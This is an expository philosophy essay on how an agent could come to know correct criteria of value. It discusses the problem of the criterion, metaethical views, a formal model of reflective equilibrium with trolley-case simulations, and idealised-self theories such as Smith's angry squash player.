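# How an Agent Can Come to Know the Correct Criteria of Value

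## What it would be to discover the right criteria of value

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies whether and how people can know anything about right and wrong. It overlaps with metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Both fields deal with how an agent could find out which standards make one set of values correct and another mistaken.

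An agent's *value system* is its judgements about what is good, right or worth doing, and the priorities among them. A *criterion of value* is a standard that determines whether such a judgement, or a whole value system, is correct. Two candidates are "only happiness is good in itself" and "an act is right only if everyone it affects could accept the rule behind it". Philosophers have proposed many such criteria but have no agreed way to tell which one is correct.

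Suppose Ruth and Daniel are sitting with their dying uncle, who asks them whether his estranged son ever forgave him. They both know the son did not. Ruth thinks they should tell him so, as gently as they can, while Daniel thinks they should say yes. They agree about how long their uncle has left, how he would take the news and how unlikely he is to discover a lie. They both value honesty and kindness, but Ruth ranks honesty higher and Daniel ranks kindness higher. Later each of them wonders which ranking is correct, and what standard could determine that.

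Many moral disagreements are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, there is considerable psychological and anthropological evidence that people everywhere share a few core values, such as benevolence, fairness and loyalty, but they interpret them differently and rank them differently when they conflict. So Ruth and Daniel will make little progress by listing the values they share. Ruth may argue that people cannot trust each other without honesty, and Daniel may answer that trust matters because it lets people look after each other. Each is then defending a ranking with a standard that already favours it.

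### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the criterion, or the "diallelus" (the wheel). Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) takes its statement of the problem from Montaigne. To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure that separates true appearances from false ones. To know whether the procedure works, we have to check that it separates them correctly, and we can't do that unless we already know which appearances are true.

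Chisholm illustrates the problem by comparing beliefs to apples. People can sort good apples from bad because they already know how a good apple looks, feels and tastes. Someone sorting beliefs has no such test, because he is still looking for one. He could look for a good method of choosing a test, but he would then need a way to recognise that method, and so on without end.

Chisholm divides the problem into question A, what we know, and question B, how we are to decide whether we know. We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* quotes Michael DePaul's moral version of the two questions: "Which of our actions are morally right?" and "What are the criteria of ..." For Ruth and Daniel, A becomes "which rankings of values are correct?" and B becomes "what makes a ranking correct?"

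A criterion in this sense must pick out right or wrong acts by features that are not accidental to their rightness or wrongness. Depaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, gives the example of the statement that all killings of Jews at Auschwitz in 1944 were wrong. This statement is not a criterion because it picks out wrong acts by their place and date, which are accidental to their wrongness. He also distinguishes a criterion from a procedure. Some procedures for identifying right acts involve looking for a particular property, but others name no such property. If any procedure counted as an answer to B, the contrast between starting from cases and starting from criteria would disappear, because a person who generalises from cases is also following a procedure.

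The main source for this problem is Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from around the second century CE. Sextus distinguishes two senses of "criterion": a standard for believing that something is or is not real, and a standard of action, by which people do some things and refrain from others. Ruth and Daniel want a standard of action, but they also want to know whether it is correct, so they need a standard of belief too.

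Sextus also sets out five "modes", patterns of argument that lead a person to suspend judgement, and three of them cover the ways Ruth could defend her ranking. If she supports it with a principle, and that principle with another, she faces a regress. If she simply assumes a principle, Daniel is equally entitled to assume the opposite. If she supports the principle with judgements she derived from it, she argues in a circle.

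### Where an agent could start

Chisholm calls people who start with an answer to B "methodists". A methodist about value adopts a general criterion, say that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and then accepts whatever verdicts follow from it. Chisholm objects that the methodist has offered no reason for this sweeping generalisation. He also objects that a person who applies a criterion strictly may reject correct judgements along with mistaken ones, as Hume did when his criterion, that knowledge must derive from sensation, left him unable to claim knowledge of trees or houses. A strict hedonist has a similar problem, since she has to count a torturer's enjoyment as good in itself. If she drops hedonism for that reason, she already trusted her judgement about the torturer more than her criterion.

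Particularists think one should start with cases one is sure of and work out criteria that fit them. Chisholm's model is the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who said that he knew he had a hand and that any theory implying otherwise should be rejected. Chisholm would have us trust the senses and memory until something about a particular occasion makes us suspect them. The nearest moral counterpart to Moore's hand is probably Peter Singer's example of a toddler drowning in a shallow pond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology, people across all cultures agree that a passer-by should wade in to save the child, even though it will ruin his new suit.

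Particularism's drawback is that its starting points have no support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a particularist who gives reasons for them has either moved to different starting points or stopped being a particularist. Chisholm admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." He thought the sceptic was no better off, since the sceptic also makes an assumption, that neither question has an answer independent of the other.

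Particularism is harder to apply in ethics than in the theory of knowledge. Hardly anyone who looks at Moore's hand doubts that it is there. Ruth and Daniel will also agree about the drowning child, but that case cannot help them rank honesty and kindness, because the two do not conflict in it. Their judgements differ in the cases that would help.

An agent might instead start with both judgements about cases and general principles, and revise each in light of the other until they fit (John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium"). Depaul defends such a method. Some of Rawls's critics had objected that such a mixed set of starting points could not support a moral theory. Depaul replies that they still assumed an inquirer must choose between particular judgements and general principles. However, he does not claim to have solved the problem of the criterion, and he grants Chisholm's point that nobody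 can prove which way of starting is right.

The remaining option is not to start looking for the right criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes how Sextus applied his scepticism to values. Greeks thought tattooing shameful, while many Egyptians and Sarmatians tattooed their babies, and a person who takes both facts seriously will be unsure which side to agree with. Sextus suspends judgement on whether anything is good or bad by nature, and he doesn't deny it either, since a denial would also be a claim to knowledge. He lives by following hunger and thirst, the skills he has learned, and local law and custom, without holding that any of these is correct.

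Vlasits, in *Pyrrhonism and the Dialectical Methods*, reads the second book of the *Outlines* as Sextus's response to the obvious complaint that the sceptic reaches no answers because he inquires badly. Anyone who makes this complaint must be able to say what the right method of inquiry is, and Sextus argues that we should suspend judgement on whether any of the available methods is reliable. This defence of the sceptic seems to me too strong to dismiss quickly, but it gives Ruth and Daniel little help.

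They can follow custom in answering their uncle, but they will not learn whether the custom is good. A sceptic who grew up among slaveholders would have no grounds for saying his neighbours were wrong.

### What there would be to discover

How serious all this is depends on what the agent is trying to find, which philosophers also disagree about. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, identifies the main disagreement as whether any evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. *Realists* about value hold that some are. The attitudes in question include desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what is good, right or a reason, both those we have now and those we would have on reflection. Street's example is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Its truth depends partly on what Hitler valued, since he would not have been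 depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, a realist thinks the claim is true whatever attitude anyone, including Hitler, takes towards it.

A *naturalist realist* holds that evaluative facts are natural facts, which can cause and explain things. On this view, Ruth and Daniel would be finding out something about the world, perhaps which ranking does more for people's happiness, and a mistake would be an ordinary factual one. This makes the search less mysterious, but they would still need a reason to think happiness was the right fact to look for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* puts it, no amount of empirical investigation seems enough to settle a moral question without some moral assumption.

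A *non-naturalist realist* holds that evaluative facts cannot be reduced to natural facts and cause nothing. On this view, Ruth and Daniel would be trying to grasp a truth that existed before anyone thought about it and that everyone might miss forever. The non-naturalist then has to explain how people learn anything about facts that have no effects on them.

*Constructivists* hold that evaluative truths depend on what follows from a practical standpoint or from a suitable procedure. In the version Street uses as an illustration, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she does. On this view, Daniel would be discovering what his own commitments imply.

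Daniel could get this wrong by ranking kindness first today although his other judgements, properly thought through, would lead him to put honesty first. Constructivists also expect people to make mistakes about value, so such mistakes are no evidence for realism. Realists and constructivists disagree about whether an entire evaluative outlook could survive perfect reflection and still be mistaken. They may also disagree about how many right answers there are. If each agent's own standpoint determines the right answer, Ruth and Daniel could both be right about their own reasons, and a constructivist who wants a single answer has to find a standpoint or procedure that binds them both.

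Expressivists think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, rather than a belief about a fact. On this view, Ruth and Daniel would have to ask which ranking to endorse before they could ask what it means to call one correct. Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim to state facts, but that there are no such facts. If they are right, neither ranking is correct and there are no correct criteria to discover.

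### Three meanings of "more rational"

One proposal is that the correct values are the ones a more rational agent would hold. "More rational" can mean at least three things, and some support the proposal better than others.

"Right" can mean *better informed*. Learning the facts settles or narrows some moral disputes, and so does removing bias. A man facing execution, for example, is badly placed to judge capital punishment. But people who agree on the facts, as Ruth and Daniel do, can still disagree morally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology, two people agree that capital punishment deters nobody but still disagree about it, because one of them believes that death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes.

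It can also mean *more coherent*. If Daniel condemns doctors who lie to the dying, he should either explain to himself why his own lie is different or change his mind about his lie or theirs. Reasoning well from the attitudes one has is *procedural rationality*. It constrains a value system only through the attitudes already in it, so an agent with strange values might have plenty of it. Hume even claimed that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

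Most people feel that someone with that preference has gone wrong somewhere, even if he knows all the facts and never contradicts himself. They are using "rational" to mean *responsive to the reasons there are*. This *substantive rationality* may require an agent to have particular values, and an agent with more of it has better values almost by definition.

For the same reason, the third sense is of little use in a search for the right criteria. Ruth is more responsive to reasons if honesty gives the stronger reason at the uncle's bedside, and Daniel is if kindness does. Unless some independent sign marked out the better judge, they would have to know which reason is stronger before they could tell which of them to trust. An appeal to substantive rationality also assumes that there are reasons for the agent to respond to, and metaethicists disagree about where those reasons come from. On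 the constructivist view that Street describes, responding to one's reasons is the same as bringing one's own judgements into reflective equilibrium, but a realist has to mean something more by it.

Ten cases from the literature bear on these questions. The trolley cases test whether an agent can make progress by adjusting judgements and principles to each other. The angry squash player tests whether a more rational version of oneself is a good guide, and the friend who says that eating meat is wrong tests whether another person can be. Philosophers use water and H2O, Euclid's parallel postulate and the colour red to test science, mathematics and perception, respectively, as models of moral discovery. Darwin's hive bees raise the question of whether natural selection gives us a reason to distrust our starting judgements. Cake-cutting, criminal trials and gambling help distinguish procedures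 that track a correct result from those that create one. The coherent Caligula tests whether consistency can rule out terrible values. The Quakers' turn against slavery tests whether any of these accounts fits an actual historical change.

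## The trolley cases: adjusting judgements and principles to each other

A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In a second case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to push the man, although either act kills one person and saves five. A philosopher who wants to explain both judgements looks for a principle that fits them. If every principle she finds attractive conflicts with one of the judgements, she has to give up either a judgement or those principles.

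Nelson Goodman described this kind of reasoning in a discussion of logic in the 1950s. He thought that people justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept, and justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they change one of them. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point "reflective equilibrium".

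According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to start from "considered judgements", which a person makes when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also let her discard judgements she has little confidence in. Ruth and Daniel are upset as they sit beside their dying uncle, so Rawls would probably tell them to think about honesty and kindness again on a calmer day.

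In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, an agent finds principles that match her initial judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology, economics and elsewhere, and she may revise any of her judgements. Brun, Betz and Beisbart's survey *Reflective equilibrium* (2025) describes an example from Manuel Cordes. British law had a principle against trying a case again. After DNA testing changed what people believed about the evidence in old cases, the principle conflicted with their judgements about those cases, and lawmakers gave it up.

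Rawls compared the project to describing a speaker's sense of grammar. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is badly formed but usually cannot state the rule it breaks. A linguist proposes rules and tests them against her judgements. He may discount a judgement as a slip, perhaps because she was tired, but it would be strange for him to tell her that her whole language was mistaken.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, report Peter Singer's objection to comparing moral philosophy with linguistics. If moral philosophers worked like linguists, they could correct a judgement only when it was a slip. A slaveholder's belief that he may own people need not be a slip, since it may express his moral sense accurately. Beisbart and Brun drop the comparison in response, and they seem right to. It suits narrow equilibrium, which describes the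 values someone already has, but an agent who wants to know whether those values are correct needs a method that can overturn them.

### A formal model

These descriptions do not specify how far an agent should revise a judgement to save a principle, or when she should stop. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) gives rules exact enough for a computer to follow. Its model begins with a pool of sentences about some topic, the negation of each sentence, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. The agent's *commitments* (C) are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still be inconsistent given the arguments. Her *theory* (T) is a set of principles from the same pool, and it must be consistent even given the arguments. The theory's *content* is everything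 that follows from the principles.

Three measures, each running from 0 to 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

- *Account* (A) is the fit between the commitments and the theory's content. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and a penalty of 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no view.
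- *Systematicity* (S) is higher when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* (F) is the closeness of the current commitments to the initial ones (C₀). There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, and none for new commitments.

To calculate account or faithfulness, one adds up the penalties, divides by the number of sentences in the pool (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, one small mismatch lowers the score only slightly, and each further mismatch lowers it by more. For systematicity, one takes the number of principles minus one, divides it by the number of sentences in the theory's content, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1.

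The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

The agent starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She first holds her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest Z. Then she holds that theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest Z. She keeps alternating until neither step changes anything. If several options tie for the highest Z, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

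This process always ends. The agent changes her theory or her commitments only when the change raises Z, so she can never return to a combination she has left. Because the pool is finite, there are only finitely many combinations, and she must eventually reach one that neither step can improve.

An agent who changes only one half of her view at a time may still stop without reaching what Beisbart and colleagues call a "full" equilibrium. This is a state in which no other combination in the whole model has a higher Z, and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. In one test with 500 random starts, 95% of the processes ended at a highest-scoring combination, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

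### Which trolley judgement goes

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to four sentences adapted from an article on trolley cases by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Short names make them easier to follow:

- *Judge*: when rioters are about to kill five hostages, a judge must not save them by having an innocent person convicted and executed.
- *Switch*: the bystander may turn the trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
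- *Bridge*: the bystander on the bridge must not push the man into the trolley's path to save the five.
- *Principle*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Principle implies Judge and Bridge, and it also implies that Switch is false. The agent begins by accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Principle. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel states only where the process ends, but the scores along the way follow from the formulas. These are the leading candidates when the agent first chooses a theory:

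| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch, Bridge | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Judge, Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Judge, Bridge | 0.938 | 0.75 | 0.878 |

Faithfulness is 1 in every row because she has not changed any commitments yet. A theory made up of her three judgements would fit them almost perfectly, but it would need three principles. She adopts Principle instead, although it contradicts one of her judgements.

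Next she revises her commitments to suit it. If she accepts Principle, Z is 0.966 if she keeps Switch, 0.991 if she stops having a view on it, and 0.994 if she rejects it. She therefore accepts Principle and rejects Switch, giving up the judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley. Neither step changes anything after this, and she is in full equilibrium.

That is a large change of mind, and it lowers her faithfulness by about 0.006. The drop would be the same if she had been certain about the bystander and had only a hunch about the judge, because the model doesn't weight her commitments by how confident she is in them. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they could add such weights. A real person who was surer of Switch than of any general rule about killing would have a good reason to reject Principle instead.

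The result also depends on how much the agent cares about simplicity. Freivogel checks that his results are robust by using other weights, including 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Following the same rules with these weights, the agent adopts her three judgements as her theory, keeps Switch and rejects Principle. She stops at a Z of 0.95. With these weights too, accepting Principle and rejecting Switch would give 0.994, but she cannot get there without changing her theory and her commitments at the same time.

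Two people with the same judgements and arguments could settle on opposite views about the bystander because one of them gives more weight to simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights belong to the method, vary with the topic or are up to the agent. Someone looking for the correct criteria of value will want to know which weights are correct, which raises the problem of the criterion again.

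### Do different agents reach the same equilibrium?

Critics have long suspected that people who start from different values and apply the method well will finish with different values. Freivogel tested this by simulation. He generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences and their negations, and gave each structure two random sets of starting commitments. All 26,000 starts used the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

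Only 13,621 of the starts led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel set the others aside, since a bad result is no objection to the method if the agent hasn't reached a full equilibrium, which is the method's goal. Of the starts that succeeded, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one full equilibrium. The rest led to several, because the agent sometimes had to break a tie at random.

Two different starts led to the same equilibrium much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each start led to exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27%) reached the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points, but he doubts that real inquiries, which involve far more than seven sentences, would do as well.

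He also checked whether pairs of sets of commitments were *compatible*, a weaker condition than complete agreement. Two sets are compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of those that began compatible became incompatible.

Part of that rise occurred because each agent removed contradictions from her own views, not because the agents moved closer to each other. Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible whenever either of the two sets contradicts itself, as many of the random starting sets did, whereas full equilibria are always consistent. The average sentence-by-sentence similarity between the two sets, measured separately, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

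Freivogel thinks the demand for systematic theories explains why agreement grows, and his robustness checks support this. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57% when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only from 13% to 23% when it had a weight of 0.10. Agents who insist on simple theories have fewer theories to choose from, so they agree more often. This matters for anyone who hopes to use agreement as evidence of moral truth, because agreement increased even though the sentences in the simulation had no content and there was no truth for the agents to find.

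Freivogel tested the charge that "anything goes" by trying all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments for each of 30 argument structures. In a typical structure, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they ended in only 22 different sets of commitments, so the method eliminates many positions. However, in all 30 structures, every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and its negation in another.

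Freivogel is not much troubled by this. A single starting point almost never led to equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation (8 of 30,879 cases), so the variety comes from differences between the agents, who could revise further once they learned about each other. This defends the method against the charge that it is arbitrary for any one agent, but it does not help an onlooker who wants to know whether the bystander may turn the trolley. If he knows only that someone is in equilibrium, he cannot tell which answer she gives, let alone whether it is right.

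Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and reached a more pessimistic result. Their agents meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new thought experiment. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. Each agent's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can change the typical case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. She never reopens a case she has decided. This procedure guarantees that every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium of her own.

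Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with communities of ten agents who did not talk to each other. When the agents began with different rules, they usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. When they all began with the same rule, they still drifted apart, and they drifted further the more intuitions they had, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule required another choice. They converged well only if they also had the same way of handling conflicts, the same ranking of the features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share all of this.

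Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing their model directly with that of Beisbart and colleagues, in which the agent has the whole pool of sentences available from the beginning. But their work adds to Freivogel's by showing that people can diverge even when they start with the same commitments. Freivogel's pairs of agents began with different commitments, so it is unsurprising that many of them ended with different ones. Ruth and Daniel may once have agreed about everything, and then diverged because Ruth happened to think first about a patient whom a kind lie had harmed.

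In later work summarised by Brun and colleagues, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let the agents communicate. Each agent treats the others' verdicts as precedents, and better-connected groups are more likely to settle on one principle. This result is encouraging for reaching agreement but is weaker evidence that the community is right, because agents who follow precedents would also converge on an early mistake.

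### Systematised prejudice

Singer and the American philosopher Richard Brandt raised the more basic objection that moral judgements often come from prejudice, religious upbringing or unexamined custom, and that making them fit together doesn't change where they came from. Brandt called the method a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He also argued that the strength of a person's belief is no reason to think it credible. If none of her starting judgements is credible, they may still be fiction after she has made them coherent.

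Whether the method is this conservative depends partly on the details, and Beisbart and colleagues point out that in their model it depends on the weight given to faithfulness. The agent in the trolley example reversed a judgement about life and death with very little penalty. But some restraint is necessary, because without it she could pick any theory she liked and change all her commitments to match.

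Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a case that is harder to answer, in which someone judges that killing people at random is morally required. He may be well informed, calm, disinterested and confident, and then this counts as one of his considered judgements. If his commitments are exactly what follows from that one principle, he scores 1 for each of account, systematicity and faithfulness in the formal model before he has done any thinking. No choice of weights would then give him a reason to revise anything.

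One reply is that this agent is only in narrow equilibrium, and that wide equilibrium would give him more reason to revise his views. Beisbart and Brun discuss a similar case. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads several times, and some of them might find a principle that fits their bets. Once they accept probability theory, they have a reason to reject both the principle and the bets. Background theories can also show that a judgement came from an unreliable source. Singer has argued, for example, that people recoil from the footbridge case because their ancestors evolved to respond to violence at close range, and a defender of wide equilibrium can add his argument to the theories an agent should consider.

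Singer complains that the method is close to vacuous if it absorbs every criticism of it. T. M. Scanlon replies that it is not, because it forbids an agent to treat any class of judgements as settled or to exclude any class from the start. His reply seems to show that the method has some content, and it also makes clear how much the method depends on background theories.

It is not obvious that ethics has a background theory that could help Kelly and McGrath's killer as probability theory helps the gambler. The gambler can accept probability theory on grounds that have nothing to do with his bets. Norman Daniels wanted moral background theories to be similarly independent of the judgements they were supposed to test. Psychology might meet this condition and explain how the killer came to hold his view. But to conclude that the view is mistaken, the killer must also believe that judgements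 with such a history are unreliable guides to what is right, and he will probably need other moral judgements to support that belief. If he has none that he trusts, wide equilibrium may leave his view unchanged.

Beisbart and Brun themselves answer that justification requires more than coherence. Some of an agent's commitments must also have *independent credibility*, meaning credibility that does not come from their fit with her other commitments. No commitment needs enough independent credibility to be justified by that alone, because belonging to a coherent and systematic view makes it more credible. Reflective equilibrium therefore differs from pure coherentism, on which consistency and mutual support are sufficient, and the killer's views can be coherent without being justified.

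They reply to Brandt that what a normal agent finds credible corresponds reasonably well to what is credible. They admit that this is an assumption, but say that everyone who is not a sceptic about justification has to make it. They also admit that somebody still has to show how much independent credibility is needed and that coherence can raise it far enough.

This is probably the best answer to the killer, but it requires deciding at the start which agents are normal and which of their judgements are credible. Beisbart and Brun leave that decision to specific theories of intuition, memory and so on, which an agent would justify by reaching a further equilibrium. They think we should not expect any method to turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. If an inquirer shares most of the killer's values without knowing that anything is wrong with them, the method will not reveal the problem.

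Others, such as the pluralist Freivogel, accept that there may be several good end points. Scanlon argues that judging two equilibria equally justified is as objective as judging one better than the other, but he does not think that every conscientious person is justified. If someone reaches a different equilibrium, he thinks we should look for where we diverged and ask which of us made the better decision there. This is sensible, but it relies on our own judgement of which decision was better.

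Folke Tersman would have people deal with disagreement earlier. As Brun and colleagues report, he argues that if a person as well placed as you disagrees with one of your judgements, you should not count it as a considered judgement. Ruth and Daniel would both have to set aside their views about the lie and work from what they agree on. This should bring their equilibria closer together. Tersman concedes that it also leaves them with fewer judgements with which to choose between theories, so each is more likely to find that several theories fit equally well. This is a particular problem for Ruth and Daniel, because they would lose their judgements about how to weigh honesty against kindness.

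### What equilibrium would show

Rawls once described the search for reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. On that reading, the agent in the trolley example has learned about herself that, given her other judgements and her taste for simple theories, she does not really think the bystander may turn the trolley. Realists and constructivists both want equilibrium to provide more than self-knowledge.

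For a realist, equilibrium is at most evidence that a view is true. There is a fact about whether the bystander may turn the trolley, and the agent's change of mind took her either towards that fact or away from it. Some realists, such as David Brink, think that a wide equilibrium gives real support to the view someone reaches. This requires the starting judgements to have some connection with moral facts, because the revision steps don't supply one. Many realists also hope for convergence. Kelly and McGrath suggest that a good method should bring rational inquirers together over time, and the simulations give little reason to think that reflective equilibrium will do so on its own. If people don't converge, realism could still be true, because they may fail to agree on facts that exist. But each of them would have less reason to believe that she had found those facts.

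A constructivist of the kind Street describes can account for disagreement more easily, since on her view two people in different equilibria may have different reasons. She can also explain how someone could be stable and still mistaken. With the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, for example, the agent who kept Switch had stopped revising even though another available combination did better by her own standards.

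Constructivists have difficulty with agents who can reach more than one full equilibrium. In Freivogel's simulations, 23% of the starting points that led to full equilibrium could lead to more than one, depending on how a tie was broken. If the bystander must turn the trolley according to one equilibrium but must not according to another, the constructivist has to say that he has no settled reason either way, or that his reason depends on a random choice he made while thinking. She must also decide what to say about Kelly and McGrath's killer, whose equilibrium seems to give him a reason to kill. Constructivists face the same problem with any coherent agent whose values are terrible.

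## The angry squash player: taking guidance from a more rational self

An agent who adjusts her judgements and principles to each other has only her own information, imagination and reasoning to work with. If these are poor, she may do better to ask what she would want if they were better. Several philosophers make the stronger claim that what an idealised version of a person would want determines what is good for that person, or what she has reason to do.

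A case from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) shows why this is attractive. A man who wants a gin and tonic is about to pour tonic into a glass of what he believes is gin. The glass contains petrol. He is behaving sensibly given what he believes, but Williams thinks he has no reason to drink what is in the glass. If he knew it was petrol, he would no longer want to drink it.

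In Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from motives she already has. The reasoning must not rely on false beliefs, and she must know the relevant facts. She may also use her imagination, because a vivid picture of an outcome can create a desire or remove one.

The drinker's mistake is easy to correct because it concerns only the means. He can still want a gin and tonic and look for a different bottle. Ruth and Daniel already agree on the facts, so this kind of correction would not settle how they should rank honesty and kindness. An idealised self can help them only if idealisation also changes what a person wants for its own sake.

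### What each theory idealises

Richard Brandt, the critic of reflective equilibrium, thought it often would. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he defined a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or arise from it. In this therapy, a person thinks about the relevant information repeatedly and vividly, at times when it could affect the desire, while nobody praises or threatens her. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. If so, the aversion was irrational. Brandt counted only *available* information, so his idealised agent can share the errors of her time. By available information he meant logic, the accepted science of the person's day and whatever the public evidence supports.

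In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton idealises much further. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the relevant laws of nature. This idealised person, A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, were A+ in A's actual condition and circumstances.

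Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how much Lonnie would dislike clear fluids and what would happen to him without them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so they, rather than the milk, are good for Lonnie.

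Railton means this as an account of what is good *for* someone, which he separates from what is morally right. He accepts that some people, because of how they are made, may need rather repellent things to flourish. He would rather call such ends morally bad than pretend that nobody could benefit from them.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) looks back on the more demanding theory of reasons for action in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The theory's idealised agent is immune to reasoned criticism. She knows all the means to her ends and has no false beliefs about them, and she wants each means in proportion to how much she wants the end and how confident she is that the means will work. Her desires for ends must be suitably general and form a maximally coherent and unified set. They must also fit her imagination, which they fail to do if imagining some state of affairs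 for what it is would please her but she has no inclination to bring it about.

The book also required all agents who meet these standards to want the same things as ends, a condition that Brandt and Railton do not impose.

### Shaking hands

The angry squash player first appeared in Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975). Michael Smith reworked the case in *Internal Reasons* (1995), which García Duque quotes at length in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere* (2019). The player has lost so humiliatingly that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational version of him would be calm, have no such desire, and stride over to shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player gets that close, he may well hit his opponent, so Smith thinks the actual player has reason to smile politely and leave as soon as possible.

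This verdict depends on how one takes guidance from an idealised self. On the *example model*, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want to do in the rational self's own situation. On the *advice model*, she has reason to do what her fully rational self would want *her* to do in her actual situation. The calm player wants to cross the court and shake hands, so on the example model the angry player has reason to do the same. But the calm player also knows what the angry player is likely to do there and wants him to leave, so on the advice model the angry player has reason to leave.

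The example model involves a mistake that Robert Shope named the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. A philosopher commits it by defining a fact about something in terms of what would be true under a certain condition, while overlooking that the condition would change that thing. Here the fact is what the angry player has reason to do, and the condition is that he is fully rational. If he were fully rational, he would not be angry, and his anger is what gives him a reason to stay away.

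Railton avoids the same mistake in a footnote about information. A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it. If A's good consisted in what A+ wants for himself, learning would never be good for anyone. The same problem arises with everything people do to make up for their faults. A fully rational person doesn't need to count to ten, lock away the whisky or ask a friend to check her reasoning.

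Smith gives another case, in which self-control is painful. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible in the long term. He would get more pleasure from eating an apple than a chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But the chocolate tempts him, and he can resist it only by pinching himself. The example model implies that he should eat the apple however much the pinch hurts. On the advice model, his ideal self weighs the pain against the extra pleasure. If the pinch would hurt too much, the man should have the chocolate.

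García Duque doubts that the two models really differ. He argues that nothing prevents the ideal self from advising a handshake, and that plenty of defeated players manage to shake hands. This is true, and the models agree for those players, but a single player who would lose control is enough to show that the models differ.

García Duque also complains that Smith's adviser settles for second best. He has found a difficulty here, because the advice model does not determine which of an agent's faults the adviser should take as fixed. If the player cannot control himself, he should leave. But if he could shake hands with a little effort and won't make it, his unwillingness is a poor excuse for leaving.

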